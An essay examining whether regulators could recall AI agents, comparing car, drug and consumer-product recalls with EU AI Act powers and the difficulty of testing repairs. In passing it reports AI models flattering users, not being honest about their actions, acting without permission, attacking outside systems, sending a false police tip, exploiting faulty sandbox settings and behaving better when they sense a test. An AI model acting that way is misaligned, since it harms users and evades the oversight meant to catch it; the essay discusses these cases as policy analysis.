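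NHTSA's investigations are slower than Marcus's comparison suggests. *Resources Related to Investigations and Recalls* gives a target of eight months for a preliminary evaluation and 18 for a full engineering analysis. A leading AI developer may release several models in that time. But manufacturers begin most recalls themselves, before the agency gets involved. They have to report defects they discover, and they know that NHTSA can take them to court.

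Software can also need a recall. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars because its driver-assistance system did too little to keep drivers attentive. It fixed them with an over-the-air software update, which reached almost every car within weeks and saved most owners a trip to a garage. It was much harder to show that the update had made the cars safer. Four months after the recall, NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the update had worked, because updated cars were still crashing.

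### Consumer products and drugs

A company that learns its toaster could seriously injure someone generally has to tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission within 24 hours. The commission can order a recall after a hearing, but it usually negotiates one.

The FDA can order recalls of vaccines and some controlled drugs, but for most medicines it has to ask the company to recall them. If the company refuses, the agency can go to court to seize the stock, or it can begin to withdraw its approval.

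Drugs are probably a better comparison for AI than brakes. A mechanic can find a cracked brake line, but examining a Vioxx pill would not have revealed the painkiller's fault. Merck withdrew it in 2004 after a trial of about 2,600 patients showed that it roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes. An AI agent's faults are similarly hard to find, since it may complete thousands of tasks properly and then do something alarming, and engineers often can't identify the part of the model responsible.

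### OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o

OpenAI once did something close to a voluntary recall. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made the chatbot flatter users, praising bad ideas and endorsing people's doubts and angry impulses. OpenAI began restoring the previous version on 28 April and finished about a day later.

OpenAI's tests had missed the model's flattery, and a small trial suggested that users liked the new version. A few expert testers thought the model seemed slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway. Users noticed within days and posted examples that were easy to recognise.

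This withdrawal was easy because OpenAI ran every copy on computers it controlled and had an earlier version that people had already used for some time. The recall Marcus proposes couldn't rely on replacing an agent with last month's version, because he thinks the whole current generation of agents is defective.

A company can also cancel a model before release, as OpenAI did in September 2026 with GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Pearl (2026) reports in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* that the model was not always honest about its actions and would push ahead without permission. This was not a recall, because no customer had the model yet, but it shows that a developer can treat such behaviour as a serious fault without waiting for a disaster.

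### What would count as a defect

American law treats a vehicle problem as a safety defect if it poses an unreasonable risk and may exist in a group of vehicles of the same design. A steering column that breaks qualifies, while a faulty radio or worn brake pads do not. A shared design is easy to establish for AI, since every copy of a model has the same weights, but it is harder to decide how much risk is unreasonable.

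All language models make mistakes, so a regulator that treated every wrong answer as a defect would have to recall all of them. It could instead focus on actions the user had no authority to permit, such as entering someone else's server. The Philadelphia tip would be harder to classify. Anthropic thinks the model was only producing example content, and the instructions had left a gap. One could blame the model for sending the police a false tip, or the researchers for giving it access to live websites.

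Vehicle law avoids some of this argument by also letting NHTSA require a recall when a car fails a federal safety standard, without having to show that the failure is an unreasonable risk. Advanced AI has no such standards, but the evolving best practices that Marcus described to Brangham and Norris in August could supply some. He wanted companies to use the best available sandboxes and check that they work. An agency could then recall an agent sold without adequate monitoring, even if the agent had not yet hurt anyone.

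### Who could order a recall today

The European Commission has the clearest power to recall an AI product. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 11 September 2026 that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". These powers under the AI Act took effect on 2 August and apply directly to the developers of general-purpose models (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

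The Commission can demand documents under Article 91 of the Act and evaluate a model under Article 92, using its own staff or outside experts. Under Article 93, it can require developers to reduce a risk, restrict a model or take it off the European market. Usually the Commission and the developer talk first, and the developer can offer commitments that the Commission makes binding. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. It can also fine a developer for giving a misleading answer to a request for information or refusing access to a model.

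Under the Act, withdrawing an AI system means stopping its further supply, while recalling it means getting it back from those who already have it or disabling it. By mid-September the Commission had requested information from more than 30 companies but had not ordered a recall. By then, the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

American law gives the government no general power to recall an AI product, and in his post Marcus does not name a statute that the White House could use. Several agencies have partial powers. NHTSA can act when the AI is in a car, and the FDA can order the recall of a dangerous medical device, including one that runs on AI. The Consumer Product Safety Commission's law covers articles sold to consumers, and it is doubtful whether that includes a model running in a developer's data centre.

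The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can ask a court to stop an unfair or deceptive practice. In 2023 it obtained an order barring the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using facial recognition for security, after the system wrongly identified customers as shoplifters. In September 2026 the FTC opened an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers over risks to consumers and safety, as Slashdot's *FTC Is Investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and Other AI Companies Over Product Risks* (2026) reports. It could use that investigation to seek an order against a particular agent, but it would have to show substantial injury that people could not reasonably avoid and that the benefits did not outweigh. State attorneys general can seek similar orders under their own consumer laws.

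The US government has also shown that it can cut off foreign access to a model. Cornelißen cites American blocks on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 as evidence of how quickly a model can become unavailable in Europe. But such a restriction would leave an unsafe agent running in the United States. The SAFE AI draft would let the Commerce Secretary halt a dangerous model by emergency order, but Congress has not passed it.

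### Four kinds of AI product

Even a regulator with full legal power would find some models much easier to recall than others.

| Product | How a recall would reach it | What could remain in use | Who could test the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model that runs only on the developer's computers | The developer switches it off or replaces it | Nothing, unless someone has stolen the weights | Anyone with an account, though only the developer has full records |
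| Another firm's agent built on that model | The developer cuts off the model, or the firm withdraws the agent | The same agent running on a different model | The firm and the developer together, since each holds part of the records |
| A downloadable model | Websites remove the file, and the developer issues a warning | Copies people have already downloaded, and altered versions of them | Anyone, but only on the new version |
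| A model used only inside the company | The developer stops using it | Later models that it helped to build | The developer and any evaluators it admits |

A model that runs on the developer's computers is easier to recall than a car because the developer can withdraw it without users having to do anything, as OpenAI did with the GPT-4o update. Roughly a third of recalled American cars never get the repair, often because the owners ignore the recall letter or never receive it. Congress's audit office, the GAO, recommended printing "urgent" in large type on such letters, and the Department of Transportation adopted the idea.

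When a firm builds an agent on another company's model, a regulator first has to decide where the defect lies. For example, a travel agency might use a developer's model to run an agent that books hotels. If the agent breaks into a hotel's database, the model may be too aggressive, or the travel agency may have given it passwords it did not need. Withdrawing the model would stop this agent and thousands of others that had caused no harm.

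It also might not stop the agent for long. Cornelißen advises software developers to build their products so that they can switch models by changing a setting. This helps prevent a loss of service, but it would also let the travel agency restart its agent the same afternoon with another company's model, which might have the same fault. A regulator would therefore sometimes need to recall the agent itself, wherever it runs. Carmakers faced a similar problem with Takata's airbags, which could explode and throw out metal fragments. Takata had supplied many manufacturers, and each had to contact its own customers.

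Nobody can fully recall a downloadable model. In early 2023, Meta gave researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA model, and within about a week someone had posted them publicly. Meta could ask websites to remove the files but could not delete them from the computers of people who had downloaded them. Users also alter such models and share the results under new names. A regulator could still withdraw the model in the European sense by stopping the main websites from offering it. It could also warn businesses against using the model, though attackers would ignore a warning that careful users would follow.

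A model used only inside the company is not on the market, so there is nothing to recall. The European Act largely leaves out such models. Ordering the company to stop using one would be like closing an unsafe laboratory. The regulator would first have to know that the model existed, and an embedded evaluator might be the only outsider who did. OpenAI's prototype was used only internally when it led the attack on Hugging Face, so Marcus's recall from the market would not have covered it.

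### The cost of switching agents off

Recalling agents would also remove their benefits. A company may use them to write software, answer customers or find weaknesses in its computers before criminals do. Some users could not easily go back to older methods because they have reorganised their work around the agents. Even people who only chat with a model can become attached to it. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users protested, and the company restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days.

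Whether a temporary recall is worthwhile depends partly on how long the repair takes. Let *h* be the expected weekly harm from leaving the agents on, *b* their weekly benefit, *S* the one-off cost of disrupting everyone who uses them, and *T* the number of weeks until a repair is ready. The recall does more good than harm when

(*h* − *b*)*T* > *S*.

Suppose, using invented figures, that *h* is $150 million, *b* is $100 million and *S* is $400 million. A recall then pays for itself only if the repair takes more than eight weeks. If the repair took two weeks, it would be better to leave the agents running, but if it took half a year, a recall would save $900 million. If *b* is greater than *h*, no recall is worthwhile. People who fear a catastrophe will put *h* much higher, because it includes a small chance of an enormous loss.

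A regulator can make a recall less disruptive by limiting it to the dangerous part of the product. Most owners of a car with a faulty airbag keep the car and have the airbag replaced. Similarly, a developer could keep selling a model but remove its ability to act on the internet. Marcus would probably accept this. In November, he wrote in *Employees at OpenAI and Anthropic are panicking* (Marcus, 2026) that turning models into agents with internet access had made them fundamentally more dangerous, and that their power matters less than whether anyone can control them.

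Marcus's phrase "open-ended AI agents with internet access" is still too vague for a legal order. It might cover a programming assistant that looks up instructions online, or a shopping assistant that can order only from one store. A regulator could define the group by permissions, for example agents that can log in, send messages or run commands on any website without a person approving each action. This rule would exclude the shopping assistant and cover the behaviour that alarmed him. It would also annoy many users who bought an agent to avoid approving each action themselves.

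A recall can apply to everything sold in the country, whoever made it. NHTSA already works with customs officers to keep out vehicles that fail American standards. This answers the likely objection that a recall would hand the market to foreign rivals, at least for rivals that sell a service to American businesses. It works less well for downloadable models, which customs officers don't inspect, so a long recall might push some customers towards models that nobody monitors. That risk is a good reason to keep a recall short and narrow, but it doesn't justify leaving every dangerous agent on sale, since an unsafe American agent can break into American computers too.

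### Proving the defect and the repair

Vehicle recalls usually begin with complaints, but the victims of an AI agent may not complain because they don't know what happened. The Philadelphia police site flagged the false tip as spam, and nobody there knew an AI agent had written it. Only Anthropic's records showed this, and the company took more than two months to notice. A recall system for AI would need developers to search their records and report what they found, and somebody outside the company to check that they had searched properly.

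Unlike METR, NHTSA needs no invitation from the manufacturer, because it buys cars from dealers to test whether they meet its standards. A government agency could test an AI service the same way, through ordinary accounts. It would learn how the public version behaves, but it would need legal access to the developer's records to find out how often a fault had already occurred.

It is harder to test whether a repair works than to test for the defect. Anthropic said its new tools blocked every case in its October report when it tried them on those cases. This check is necessary, but engineers who know what went wrong can build a barrier against those actions, and the model may find another route. After its earlier incidents, the company built a program that blocks attempts to escape a test environment, and searched its recent internal evaluations for similar behaviour. Anthropic, which did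 this checking itself, reports in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it found no case of a model escaping to outside systems it should not have reached, but did find several faulty sandbox settings that models had used.

Rare faults also need very long tests. Imagine an agent that does something seriously wrong once in 50,000 tasks. After a repair, its developer runs 50,000 tasks without a failure. Even if the repair did nothing, the chance of such a clean run would be about

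(1 − 1/50,000)^50,000 ≈ 37%.

The developer would need about 150,000 clean tasks to bring that chance down to 5%.

Those tasks would also have to resemble real use, and agents sometimes behave differently when tested. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a study for OpenAI, compared six models in safety tests and in comparable real situations. All six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was taking a test made no significant difference to its score, but correctly explaining the test's purpose raised the score considerably, and a wrong explanation lowered it. A model that guesses the purpose of a repair test might therefore pass it and still misbehave on a customer's computer.

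The same doubt applies to Anthropic's models. Anthropic found signs in 43% of the automated audits of Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how much this changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. A regulator would need to know the size and direction of the effect when deciding whether to let a recalled agent back on sale.

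Evaluators would therefore have as much work under a recall system as they have now, and more would depend on it. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, who used to head the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, said the October disclosure showed the need for credible third-party verification. Transluce does this work, so he has an interest in saying so, but a recall would make the need hard to deny. If a recalled agent earned its developer $50 million a week, an evaluator who asked for another month of tests would cost the company about $200 million. A developer that could choose its evaluator would have a strong reason to pick a quick one. The regulator should choose the evaluator instead, and could charge the developer for the tests regardless of the results.
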